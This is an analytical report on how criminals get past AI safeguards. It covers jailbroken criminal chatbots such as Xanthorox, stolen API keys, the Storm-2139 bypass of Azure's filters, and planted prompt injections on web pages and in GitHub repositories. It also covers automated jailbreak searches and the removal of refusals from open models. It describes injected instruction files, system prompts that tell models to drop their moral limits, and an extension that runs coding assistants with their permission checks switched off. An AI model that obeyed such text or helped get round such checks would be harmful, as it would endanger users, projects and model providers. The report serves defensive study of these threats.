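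The seller of SpamGPT, a service for sending malicious email in bulk, advertises automated trial and error against spam filters. According to Group-IB, the service uses jailbroken versions of open models such as DeepSeek R1 to write and adapt messages, and tests in real time whether they reach the inbox. These are the seller's claims, and Group-IB's screenshot of the interface comes from an early test version. Still, the claims show that a criminal developer understood the value of changing a text until a filter accepts it, as the Russian espionage group did with its malware.

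### Xanthorox and the claim to be independent

Xanthorox's developer told buyers that the tool involved no jailbreak. SC Media's *AI tool for cybercrime claims advanced capabilities without jailbreaks*, from April 2025, reports the developer's claim to have built five models that did not depend on ChatGPT, Llama or Claude. The security company that drew attention to the product had seen its abilities in the developer's own videos. If the claim had been true, no outside provider could have monitored Xanthorox's users or cut them off.

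Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested Xanthorox for the security company Trend Micro and reported the results in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. It wrote clear, working code for running a concealed program on a victim's computer, which ordinary chatbots had refused to write. It had no working internet access and did not know about fairly recent vulnerabilities. It also answered in the character of a flirtatious woman, and the researchers found it hard to see why criminals would want that.

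The researchers asked Xanthorox for its system prompt and got it easily. Repeated attempts returned the same text, so the model is unlikely to have invented it. Much of it was instructions to disregard guidelines and moral limits. The researchers wondered why a developer who owned and controlled the model would need to jailbreak it. A developer with the weights could remove the refusals, or download one of the many free models that have none.

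Xanthorox's replies to Trend Micro's researchers stated that it ran on a Gemini Pro model. This is weak evidence alone because models are often wrong about themselves, and the researchers' guess at the exact version relies on the chatbot's own figure for how much text it could handle. The best evidence came from Google, which told Trend Micro that Xanthorox had been accessing its models in breach of its rules. In February 2026, Google added that the service ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, which the developer had linked together using the open-source programs Crush, HexStrike AI, LibreChat-AI and Open WebUI. Google disabled the accounts it had identified.

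Xanthorox also appears to have been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples chosen by the customer. Sancho and colleagues think most of those examples taught the model to drop its restrictions and keep up the persona. If they are right, this training, which probably ran on Google's machines, is part of the reason Xanthorox refuses less. Fine-tuning is automated and uses gradients, but it changes the model's weights instead of searching for an input, so it isn't a jailbreak in the sense used here. The evidence for fine-tuning is weaker than for the system prompt because it comes from asking the chatbot to summarise its training data.

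Its competitors follow the same pattern. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, found at the end of 2025 that "jailbreak-as-a-service" dominated the market and that no seller had a truly home-grown model. KawaiiGPT, a free program, passes its users' requests to DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi. Cato Networks had earlier found a chatbot on BreachForums that was built on top of xAI's Grok and steered by a system prompt, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Cybercriminals weaponize jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*.

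Group-IB, by contrast, reports that sellers host their own unrestricted models. Its main example is Nytheon AI, which answered without restrictions when Group-IB's analysts tried it. The disagreement is partly about wording, because the sellers describe Nytheon as a blend of open models such as DeepSeek and Llama, which an operator can host without having built them. But Group-IB also lists a product it spells "Xantrox" as self-hosted. This is probably Xanthorox, in which case at least one entry in that category reflects the seller's advertising.

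The table sets out what these products automate and how they deal with refusals, as far as the researchers describe it.

| Product | Price | Automated part | Way past refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak instructions | $30 once | None | Buyer follows a written guide |
| BRUTUS | Subscription | Not described | Reusable templates |
| SpamGPT | $50–$1,000 for tools of this type | Writing, sending and testing emails | Models already jailbroken |
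| Xanthorox | $300 a month | Malware writing and compiling, in a separate agent | System prompt, probably also fine-tuning |
| AI Pentest Checker | Free to first 50 testers | Scanning, analysis and reports | System prompt |

Operators of such services have more reason than other criminals to automate the search for jailbreaks. One working jailbreak serves every subscriber, and when a provider blocks it, the whole business stops until the operator finds another. Their position is much like that of the laboratory that tested 12,000 techniques on Claude. The system prompt that Trend Micro extracted, including its persona, reads as if a person wrote it and shows no sign of an automated search, though the final text alone can't rule out an earlier one.

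Running on another company's model has other drawbacks. Xanthorox's terms threatened to ban customers who created content that would harm companies, and its owner forbade copying bank websites. Sancho and colleagues suggest that the operator also kept internet access off because Google might have noticed. A customer who pays $300 a month for a criminal chatbot may therefore get one that is more cautious than advertised, because its operator is afraid of losing the account with the model's provider.

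### The trade in access

Forum members seem to put more effort into getting access to models than into jailbreaking them. Group-IB counted posts that combined an AI model's name with words such as "abuse", "phishing" or "scraping", which it treats as a measure of interest in guides to abusing paid interfaces. It found 4,941 in the first three quarters of 2025, against 106 jailbreak posts. The search terms are so broad that many of the 4,941 may have little to do with stolen access, but the remainder would probably still outnumber the jailbreak posts. Group-IB stresses that the number of abuse-related posts rose 176% between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025. It then fell by half, from 2,146 to 1,050, by the third quarter of 2025, though it was still well above the level of a year earlier.

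The security company ReliaQuest describes a broad market that offers jailbreak prompts for Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, discounted premium accounts, resold subscriptions, and lists of uncensored models that forum members jointly update. It concludes that criminals have moved from models built for crime to manipulating mainstream models or using open models with fewer safeguards.

Some of the access sold is stolen. Google reports that attackers regularly collect keys from One API and New API, two programs that let people in countries with censorship reach several AI services through one relay. Many owners leave the default password in place or expose the keys through badly secured pages. The thieves sell the keys, and the owners are billed for their use. The operators of the agent that Symantec caught did not need to buy keys because they used models that others had left open.

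A $4 key is as disposable as the pooled accounts that Google and Anthropic describe, and it would work equally well for an automated search. In the forum material, though, people buy the keys to run scanners, spam services and chatbots.

### Storm-2139 and its software

The best-documented case of people outside research writing their own software to get past an AI company's safeguards is the subject of a lawsuit Microsoft filed against ten unnamed people on 19 December 2024 (CyberScoop, *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*). The court unsealed the case in January 2025, and Microsoft filed an amended complaint on 27 February (Akin Gump, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint*, 2025). Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who made the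 tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and end users.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) names four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In this civil case, Microsoft alleges that they used OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, available through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, to make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

The group first collected customers' access keys that had been exposed in public sources, according to Tech Monitor. TechTarget reports that Microsoft discovered the use of stolen keys in late July 2024. A program called de3u ran on the user's computer and sent image requests to DALL·E through a reverse proxy, a server that passes requests on. The proxy used a stolen key to connect to Microsoft's service, so the requests appeared to come from a paying customer. Different defendants also ran versions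 of the proxy for other companies' models, including one for Google's cloud.

These parts automated access, which was all some people wanted. Of the seven end users in the amended complaint, Microsoft accuses four of making harmful images. The other three do not appear to have broken its content rules. They used the tool to get an expensive service on somebody else's account.

The software was also designed to get around Azure OpenAI's safeguards, which were more elaborate than a model's own refusals. Azure OpenAI ran each prompt and result through classifiers that looked for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm and graded them on four levels of severity. It also rewrote every DALL·E prompt before generating the image, to reduce risks such as deceptive images of politicians. A separate system monitored accounts for repeated abuse.

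Hughes reports in *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content* that de3u worked to bypass both the filters and the rewriting. He quotes Microsoft's allegation that the tool's features, together with programmatic access, let the defendants "reverse engineer means of circumventing" its safeguards. The tool is closer to automated jailbreaking than anything else in the forum record. Because the program handled the rewriting step, users didn't have to work out how to get round it for each picture.

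"Reverse engineer" doesn't specify whether a script or a person did the experimenting. The filter blocked a forbidden request at once and returned an error, so the defendants could have written a script that changed a prompt and resent it until no error came back. They could equally have typed prompts by hand, learned which words the filter caught and shared the advice, as people in image-making communities often do. Microsoft also gave a few approved customers full control over the filters, and a key stolen from one of them could have come with weaker safeguards already in place.

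Microsoft's filings establish that the group automated the use of stolen accounts and the sending of image requests, and they allege that the software also got past some safeguards. Finding out whether any part of the software searched for wording that would pass the filter requires examining the code. The complaint states that the defendant in Iran controlled de3u's source repositories, so Microsoft's investigators could probably do this by checking what the program did after the filter returned an error.

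## Prompt injection on web pages and in code repositories

Investigators rarely see the prompts that criminals send to models, but anyone can search web pages for planted instructions. A visiting model must be able to read a planted instruction, so a program that searches the page usually can too. Two teams published large counts of these instructions in April 2026.

### Two counts of planted instructions

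On 23 April, Google published its count of prompt injections on web pages, according to Infobae's *Google escaneó la web buscando trampas para los agentes de IA* (2026). To find out whether attackers were really using the technique, its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages each month. A program first looked for familiar phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions or sentences addressed to any AI reading the page. Gemini then judged each passage's purpose and whether it belonged to the page's own text, and people reviewed the results. These later steps mattered because most matches came from research papers, teaching material and security articles about prompt injection.

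Google sorted most of the remaining instructions into a few categories. Some were pranks, and SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* mentions one that told assistants to tweet like a baby bird. Others gave AI summaries useful context, promoted the site's own business or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never stopped sending text. The malicious instructions tried to steal data or destroy it, for example by deleting every file on the user's computer. Google thought the destructive commands were unlikely to work and that its example of data theft was an experiment by the site's author.

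Google did not see significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. It concluded that attackers had not yet "productionized this research at scale". A search for known phrases could recognise those published prompts, so the result is fairly good evidence for the pages the search covered.

Google also reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but gives no case counts for either month. The snapshots vary between 2 and 3 billion pages, so unless Google adjusted for size, a larger snapshot alone could produce such a rise. If Google counted pages, one site repeating an instruction on many pages could also have a large effect.

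The other count shows how easily this could happen. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of the October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases and then checked the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, but these pages belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly, websites). One template appeared on 1,463 pages from two hosts. Searches of two other services, which scan for machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 instructions. The table shows their purposes, and its rows add up to more than the total because some instructions had several.

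| Purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a site, product or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Only 157 of the disruptive instructions were commands to do things like delete a database. Adding the 13 attempts at theft gives about 170 instructions that resemble Google's malicious categories. If Google started with a similar number, about 55 more would account for the 32% rise.

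Most of the instructions came from site owners, many of whom wanted to stop bots from copying their pages. These owners have little reason to run a search for a stronger string, since even an instruction that usually fails may spoil some of the copied data. The instructions did usually fail in Khodayari and colleagues' 5,200 trials with 13 models. Smaller models obeyed up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

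Neither count covers the places where a careful attacker might prefer to work. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login, which excludes most social media, and it doesn't include private email or documents. Google wrote that it was reserving social media for a separate study, but it does not appear to have published one by early October 2026. An attacker who wants something from one company also doesn't need to leave an instruction on a public page. In a case Sysdig described, the attacker copied the audit language of a vulnerability advisory and sent the message straight to the company's AI agent. The attack used published research, and a scan of the web could not have found it.

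### Whether a scan could find a searched string

These scans are poor evidence about adversarial suffixes. Google acknowledges that its method "might miss uncommon signatures", and a string of the kind GCG produces would contain none of the phrases on the list. A page whose only injection was such a string would therefore never reach Gemini or the human reviewers.

The scan could find some strings by luck. An attacker might put one beside a readable instruction, as Hofer and colleagues did in their experiments. If that instruction used a familiar phrase, the scan would find the page, and a reviewer would almost certainly notice the gibberish. But an attacker with a working string has less need for familiar phrases, which filters are also most likely to block.

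A filter for improbable text could look for the strings directly, but Khodayari and colleagues rejected this because it would take too much computation to run on more than a billion pages. Checking a random sample would take much less but find very little. Readable injections appeared on about one page in 124,000, so a sample of a million pages would contain about eight, and unreadable ones are presumably rarer. It would make more sense to check every page on the 2,042 hosts where they had already found a planted instruction, since the owners or visitors of those hosts are known to try prompt injection.

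The choice of search phrases also affects what the scans show about readable injections. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found directly tell the model to drop its current task, but this partly reflects their search for phrases of that sort. Both teams could easily have missed a subtle instruction that an attacker model had written to sound like part of the page.

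The amount of copying is more informative. In the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, 54 templates account for 95%, whereas an attacker-model loop that rewrote its prompts for each target would leave much more varied wording. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Forcepoint, a security company that published findings in the same week as Google, interprets copying differently, arguing that templates shared between domains suggest "organized tooling" rather than isolated experiments.

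The repeated text could come from an automated tool, but copying would leave the same pattern. Khodayari and colleagues found one template on 1,018 hosts, almost exactly once on each, which looks like a setting that people copied between servers or that came with some piece of software. Google describes one elaborate promotional instruction that an automated marketing program seemed to have generated, but there is no sign that the program tested its text on a model and revised it. Walsh (2026) also points out, in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, that people trying to raise their search rankings were already hiding white text on white pages 25 years ago.

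### How the payloads in Unit 42's cases were written

*Fooling AI Agents*, published on 3 March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes twelve cases from the company's monitoring of the web. One page tried to make a shopping agent buy running shoes, and two sites told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Other pages demanded a donation, praised a job candidate, promoted a fake betting site or asked for a word to be repeated five million times. Unit 42 classes the wording of all twelve as social engineering, meaning that it relies on false authority, urgency or a plausible story. One also imitates the syntax of a system message.

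Social engineering accounted for 85.2% of the methods across all of Unit 42's detections. Text that imitates code or data accounted for 7.0%, and repeating the command in several languages for 2.1%. Another 1.8% was "garbled text", Unit 42's term for readable commands broken up with odd punctuation to get past keyword filters, not for adversarial suffixes. None of its categories describes a string from an automated search. Unit 42 doesn't publish the total number of detections, so the 1.8% could be a handful of pages or hundreds.

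The most elaborate case is also the closest to automation. A page selling military glasses at a false discount contained hidden instructions telling AI systems that review advertisements to approve it. The instructions included 24 attempts, using invisible characters, lookalike letters from other alphabets, encoded text and several languages. Labels in the page's code numbered the attempts as layers and named the technique used in each.

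The page's author could have used a red-teaming toolkit with prompt converters, asked a coding assistant for every known way to hide an instruction, or worked by hand from a published list. All 24 attempts carry much the same message, disguised in different ways. Including so many suggests that the author did not know which would work, since an attacker who had already tested prompts against the review system and found one that passed could have left out the rest. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack deceived a working ad reviewer.

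Forcepoint's cases also include a PayPal payment and a donation link hidden in a page's metadata. These two closely resemble two of Unit 42's cases, so the companies may have found some of the same pages. If they did, adding their cases together would overstate the number of attackers.

### hackerbot-claw

In code repositories, where projects store and share their software, an attacker can see how a model responds. A GitHub account called hackerbot-claw tried this in February 2026. The account's profile described an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, according to *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), written for the security company StepSecurity. It also asked for cryptocurrency, but nobody had sent any, according to *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026), an analysis for Pillar Security.

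Most of the attacks exploited an ordinary fault in how projects check proposed changes, and did not require deceiving a model. GitHub can automatically run tests when an outsider proposes a change to a project's code, called a pull request. Some projects had set up these tests so that the outsider's code ran with the project's own access rights. The account hid commands in scripts, file names and the names of branches (separate copies of the code), then triggered the tests.

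Ambient Code's platform used Claude Code to review pull requests. The reviewer read project instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and the workflow loaded the copy in the attacker's pull request. The attacker had replaced 109 lines of that file with instructions to alter the project's front page, save the change and post a false approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised these as a prompt injection, refused them and posted a warning. Twelve minutes later the attacker tried again with instructions that looked like an ordinary review policy, and Claude refused those too.

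Sharma calls Claude's detection the only defence that held, but the same article describes another, a workflow that let the reviewer read the pull request and post comments but not edit files. If the injection had deceived Claude, the attacker would probably have got only the false approval.

The account had also tried two injections on Datadog, a monitoring software company. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe them in *When an AI agent came knocking*, the company's own write-up. The attacker posted two false bug reports, about 14 minutes apart, which a Claude-based assistant was supposed to sort. One told the assistant to label every open report, and the other told it to change the file that lists who is responsible for the code. Claude refused both. The attacker evidently knew some of the assistant's defensive instructions, because the injected text told Claude to ignore them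 specifically.

### The number of breached repositories

Sharma's article gives three totals: at least four of seven targets, five of seven, and at least six. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* also gives five. A summary of the Pillar research by Cohen confirms three of six. Most of the differences disappear when the targets are listed separately.

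| Target | Evidence | Did the attacker's code run? |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Tests ran the altered code, which took an access token | Yes |
| Akri | Tests ran an altered script | Yes |
| Trivy | Attacker stole a token and took over the repository | Yes |
| Datadog's code scanner | Second attempt worked, and the attacker added a harmless change | Yes |
| Microsoft's AI discovery agent | A step that should take milliseconds lasted over two and a half minutes | Probably |
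| RustPython | A command started, but failed while decoding the rest | Only a fragment |
| Ambient Code's platform | Claude refused two injections | No |
| Datadog's main agent software | Claude refused two injections | No |

The attacker's code therefore ran in four repositories for certain and probably in a fifth, or six in total counting the fragment in RustPython. Cohen counts three, leaving out RustPython and treating Datadog's scanner as unconfirmed, but Hamsen and colleagues found the attacker's added change in Datadog's own audit records. SC Media's *AI bot facilitates sweeping GitHub repository compromise* relays a report that at least six projects were compromised, including Ambient Code, but by Sharma's and Cohen's accounts Ambient Code was not compromised.

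BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* lists the eight targets in the table, while Hamsen and colleagues count nine repositories in the account's activity log, with 16 pull requests and two bug reports.

### Whether one model attacked another

InfoQ describes the attempt on Ambient Code as the first documented attack by one AI on another. The target was certainly a model, but it is less clear that a model wrote the attack, because nobody has published the attacker's prompts or logs. Cohen believes that a model generated the payloads, and the speed of the campaign makes this plausible. But a person could easily have written the two instruction files, and the claim that the agent ran on Claude comes only from its profile.

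Even if a model did write them, the attempt barely resembles an attacker-model loop, in which a model reads each refusal and keeps rewriting the prompt. The attacker revised the file once, and probably read Claude's publicly posted reasons for refusing first, since the new version was subtler. At Datadog, the second message changed the goal but was just as blatant as the first. The attacker was more persistent with ordinary exploits, making six attempts on awesome-go over 18 hours before stealing the token.

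More attempts might have helped the attacker. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 40.7% chance of at least one successful injection against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a 21.7% chance against Opus 4.6. If the attempts were independent, the Sonnet figure would imply a success rate of about 0.5% per attempt, or about a 1% chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds. The chance at Ambient Code could be quite different, because the estimate comes from Anthropic's own tests and Ambient Code's reviewer was a newer Sonnet.

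The attacker could have practised in private, where a hundred strange pull requests would not have attracted attention. Ambient Code's workflow was public, and anyone can install the same reviewer on their own repository. A program could have tried variations there until one worked, and Ambient Code would have seen only the final version. But Claude caught the blunt first version within 82 seconds, which suggests that the attacker had not practised this way.

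The attacker also used models in the Trivy breach. They used the stolen access to publish a malicious version of Trivy's extension for a popular code editor. According to Cohen, the extension started up to five AI coding assistants on the developer's computer, with their permission checks switched off, and gave them a prompt of about 2,000 words. The prompt presented the theft of passwords and keys as a legally required investigation. Because the extension prompted the assistants directly, this was closer to a hand-written jailbreak than to a prompt injection. A later version had a shorter prompt with a more specific plan. Cohen found no public sign that this version had stolen anything.

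### How far the agent ran itself

Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* calls the campaign the work of a "fully autonomous exploitation engine". Cohen is more cautious and concludes that a person chose the targets and made the main decisions, using a language model "as an execution layer". Datadog Security Labs' *TeamPCP hitting supply chains, AI agents leveling up* describes an autonomous agent but says only that it was "claiming to run on" Claude Opus 4.5.

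The timing shows that the attacker used automation. Cohen found a gap of 11 seconds between copying a repository and uploading the first change, and probes that appeared and disappeared within 59 seconds. A conventional script could work this fast too, so the timing doesn't necessarily show that a model was making decisions. The profile's description of the agent scanning for nine classes and 47 sub-patterns of weakness is the attacker's own advertising.

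Other traces point to a person. Somebody started the profile page's update program by hand ten times, in four sessions that fit the waking hours of one person in the Americas. Half an hour after the theft from Trivy, the attacker cut the updates from every 30 minutes to every five hours, which made the account less conspicuous. Cohen admits that the guess about location is weak, and an agent could have decided to slow the updates.

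BoostSecurity's evidence casts doubt on whether the agent found its own targets. Another account, MegaGame10418, attacked Trivy about five hours before hackerbot-claw's campaign began and roughly 27 hours before hackerbot-claw attacked Trivy. Both accounts altered the same file to exploit the same weakness. A Trivy maintainer who examined the audit logs believes the same attacker was probably behind both. MegaGame10418 had also tried a similar attack on a practice repository a month earlier. If the maintainer is right, the attacker knew about the weakness in Trivy before the agent started work, so the campaign's most damaging breach is not evidence that the agent could find a target on its own.

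## Why automated methods are little used: the explanations tested

The clearest case of automated jailbreaking outside research is the unnamed laboratory that tried more than 12,000 techniques on Claude. Nearly every other attacker in the published records used a prompt that a person seems to have written or copied. Seven explanations could account for how rare automation is, and several may be true at once. Each implies something different about who would automate and when, so the cases can be evidence for or against it.

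### Simple prompts are enough

Attackers may write prompts by hand because that works. This fits the evidence well. A hacker got past Gemini's refusal by claiming to be a contest player, and Talos found that most of the attackers it studied needed nothing sophisticated. If the explanation is right, attackers should turn to software when handwritten prompts stop working.

A plain request has bypassed the safeguards of even a heavily guarded model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Amazon got around the safeguards by presenting a red-teaming exercise as a code-fixing task, and the whole prompt was reportedly "fix this code". The US government responded with export restrictions, and the model was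 unavailable for three weeks.

The second half of the explanation, that attackers automate when simple prompts fail, fits the evidence less well. Crucible's players did write scripts for the puzzles that nobody solved by hand, but criminals who got stuck mostly did something else. The Iranian malware developer whom Claude kept refusing split the work into harmless-looking pieces, and the Spanish-speaking thief in Talos's collection switched to an uncensored model. The success of simple prompts therefore explains why most attackers never need automation, but not why those who get stuck still avoid it.

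### Attackers lack weights or output scores

Limited access to commercial models is a good explanation for the scarcity of suffixes. Without a model's weights or token probabilities, an attacker depends on suffixes developed on other models, which succeeded on only about a fifth of requests in the best recent tests.

Lack of access to model weights is a poor explanation for the scarcity of automated loops, which need only the target's replies. Crucible's players did not need weights, and those who used scripts succeeded more often, yet few players wrote any. The laboratory that tested 12,000 techniques also had only Claude's answers to work with.

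### Search costs too much

The table compares the effort needed to jailbreak GPT-4 once in the PAIR paper's 2023 tests. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the proportions matter more than the absolute numbers.

| Method | Queries to GPT-4 per jailbreak | Access | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting a published prompt | About 33 | A chat window | Finding a prompt |
| Attacker-model loop (PAIR) | About 120 | The target's replies and a second model to write prompts | Running a program or writing a detailed instruction |
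| Suffix search (GCG) | About 25, after 256,000 private trials for each suffix | An open model's weights, a powerful graphics processor and a chat window | Running research code and picking suffixes that transfer |

The figures for pasted prompts and suffixes are the inverse of their success rates, which are 3% for an average published template and 4% for a suffix computed on Vicuna. These figures don't show what share of requests each method can jailbreak. Ten templates that average 3% can together have worked on at most 30 requests in 100, while PAIR found a jailbreak for 48. Success rates also vary widely between suffixes. The best short one in the original GCG study worked on about a third of requests to GPT-4, so someone using it would have needed only about three tries on average.

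FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has since estimated what automated jailbreaking costs in dollars. Its researchers collected more than 60 public jailbreak techniques and wrote software that recombines them automatically. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding one that worked across every domain at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyber attacks alone. The search cost less than $300 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

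If price were the main obstacle, people would already be searching for jailbreaks on the weaker models. FAR.AI's search on Grok cost a fifth as much as a month of Xanthorox. Price may well deter an ordinary criminal from attacking Fable 5, but it would hardly deter a state agency.

The estimates assume, however, that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They leave out the labour of building it, which Konstantin Berlin of Sophos considered the expensive part of attacks on classifiers. They also leave out expertise. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the project's press release, reports that of 1,000 attacks the software assembled at random, 63 became universal jailbreaks on Grok and 18 on Gemini. Of 500 attacks guided by experts, 385 became universal jailbreaks on Grok and 231 on Gemini. If each jailbreak corresponds to one attack, the experts'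 attacks were 12 times as likely to work on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. A novice running the same software would get much less from it than FAR.AI's staff did.

### People can understand, edit, teach and resell readable prompts

A person who understands why a prompt works can adapt it to a new request or repair it after the provider updates the model, while someone with an unreadable suffix has to run the search again. If this advantage matters, the jailbreaks people share should be mostly prose, and they are. Trim taught forum members a set of conversational tricks, a Chinese security bureau put a persona in its staff manual, and Microsoft's testers reported that hand-written jailbreaks circulate much more widely than suffixes.

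The main evidence against the idea that unreadable strings put attackers off comes from students at Sapienza University. They pasted ready-made strings that they could neither read nor edit, and these worked better than any other technique in their contest. Buyers of criminal chatbots don't see the jailbreak at all, because it sits in a system prompt, so a seller could put an unreadable string there without bothering them. Attackers may also be moving away from plain prose. Zico Kolter, chief scientist of Gray Swan, warned that they now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

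Readability can't explain why loops such as PAIR and TAP are rarely used. They produce prompts in ordinary English, which a forum member could edit, teach or sell as easily as ones written by hand.

### Providers ban accounts

An account that sends 90 versions of a forbidden question within two minutes risks a ban, as does one that sends a message ending in gibberish. If this risk deterred attackers, those with disposable accounts would automate first. The 12,000-technique laboratory fits this prediction fairly well, because companies that extract models' reasoning have used thousands of fraudulent accounts, although Anthropic does not say how many this laboratory had.

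Criminals do not fit the explanation that the threat of a ban deters automated searches. They also have cheap, disposable access, but no published case shows them using it to search for jailbreaks. Crucible's players risked no ban, and they seldom wrote scripts either. An attacker can also practise on a downloaded model, where no provider can see the attempts. The threat of a ban is therefore more a reason to hide an automated search than to abandon it.

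### Substitutes are cheaper

Someone who wants forbidden output can switch to another model when one refuses. The platform for biologists sent refused requests to another company's model, and Trim's tutorial advised forum members to do the same. If most attackers think this way, they will try to get access to models instead of attacking them, and Group-IB did find far more posts about abusing paid access than about jailbreaks.

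The case of the laboratory behind the 12,000 techniques also supports this explanation. It ran the best-documented automated search because it wanted Claude's own reasoning, which no other model could provide.

Stolen accounts save attackers money and keep bans off their own accounts, but they are a limited substitute for jailbreaking because a model reached through a stolen key usually refuses the same requests. Removing those refusals requires access to the model's weights.

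### How people remove refusals from open models

The usual method is abliteration, which relies on the finding that one pattern of internal activity, called the refusal direction, produces most refusals in many chat models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) describes how editing a few of the model's weight matrices suppresses this pattern. The edit requires a few hundred example prompts and one graphics processor, but no retraining. Like fine-tuning, abliteration is not a jailbreak in the sense used here.

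Young tested a claim that newer models better resist having their refusals removed. He took an older and a newer release from each of four model families, plus a pair of small Qwen models, edited them all with the same tool and gave them 972 harmful prompts. An automatic judge counted the refusals. After edits based on a refusal direction, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. After edits with a recent alternative that adjusts the weights by optimisation, it ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above. Young concludes that resistance depended on the pair, the method and the search budget, and not on the model's generation alone. Each search stopped after 100 trials, so an attacker who searched for longer might remove more refusals. He ran the optimisation method only once per model, and nobody has checked the judge's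 labels against human ones for edited models.

The tool he used, Heretic, is free and needs a single command. It was released in late 2025. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that people had been publishing about 89 new uncensored models a month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that they published about 338 a month in the four and a half months after Heretic's release. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

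Heretic is an automated search against safeguards that tries successive edits to a model and measures how many refusals remain. Hobbyists took up this kind of search in large numbers once somebody had packaged it and the result was permanent, which counts against the idea that people outside research find such methods too strange or too technical. Heretic also helps to explain why nanoGCG remains a niche package, since anyone who can run nanoGCG on an open model can run Heretic on the same model and no longer need a suffix.

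Uncensored models also attract users because nobody can recall a file that strangers have copied, whereas a provider can repair a model against a jailbreak. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models from January 2024 to early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed versions that other people had made from them in formats that suit ordinary computers. One account with 936 of these versions has since disappeared from the site, but further copies remain elsewhere.

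### Whether criminals use the uncensored models

Criminals do use uncensored models, but the evidence on how many is poor. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched three crime forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings. Twenty promoted applications that used such models. In the other twelve, experienced members explained how to build a private alternative to paid criminal chatbots such as Xanthorox, and one shared the code. Members who follow these instructions run the model themselves, so they have no provider to evade.

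The large totals are less informative. Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face. One of them, with more than 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its makers had never trained to refuse. Most people who download a popular base model have ordinary uses for it.

Two counts of applications on GitHub also differ. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read through 229 applications built on uncensored models and classed 14 (6%) as malicious, all of which offered sexual role-play or stories. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications and classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking and fraud. Some of the gap may be real growth, because the second count is later. But 10a Labs classified the applications with a single pass of a language model and did not check its labels against human judgements, so the 6% is the more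 reliable figure for its time. Neither count shows whether anybody used the applications to commit a crime. Logs such as those of Talos's thief do show this, but each covers only one attacker.

The choices of other attackers are evidence against substitution. CyberXero, the Chinese surveillance contractors and the Russian espionage group all used Claude, and Trend Micro found that jailbroken commercial models dominated the market for criminal chatbots. If free models without refusals were good enough for everyone, these attackers would not have put up with Claude's objections. One likely reason the free models fall short is their size. About 41% of the models that 10a Labs catalogued have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough for a laptop but too small for a long intrusion run by an agent.

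### What happens to the quality of the answers

A model that stops refusing may still give poor answers. Research that Young reviews measured this by training models to refuse questions on harmless subjects and then jailbreaking them, presumably because answers on those subjects were easy to check. The jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 92%. Young doesn't say how the loss varied by jailbreak method, so the result doesn't show whether a false story reduces accuracy less than a suffix does.

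Abliteration has a similar limit. In one study that Young cites, removing a refusal direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but barely improved its score on a security task, from 0.46 to 0.50. In another study, edited coding models agreed to plant vulnerabilities in software, and how often they succeeded depended on their size.

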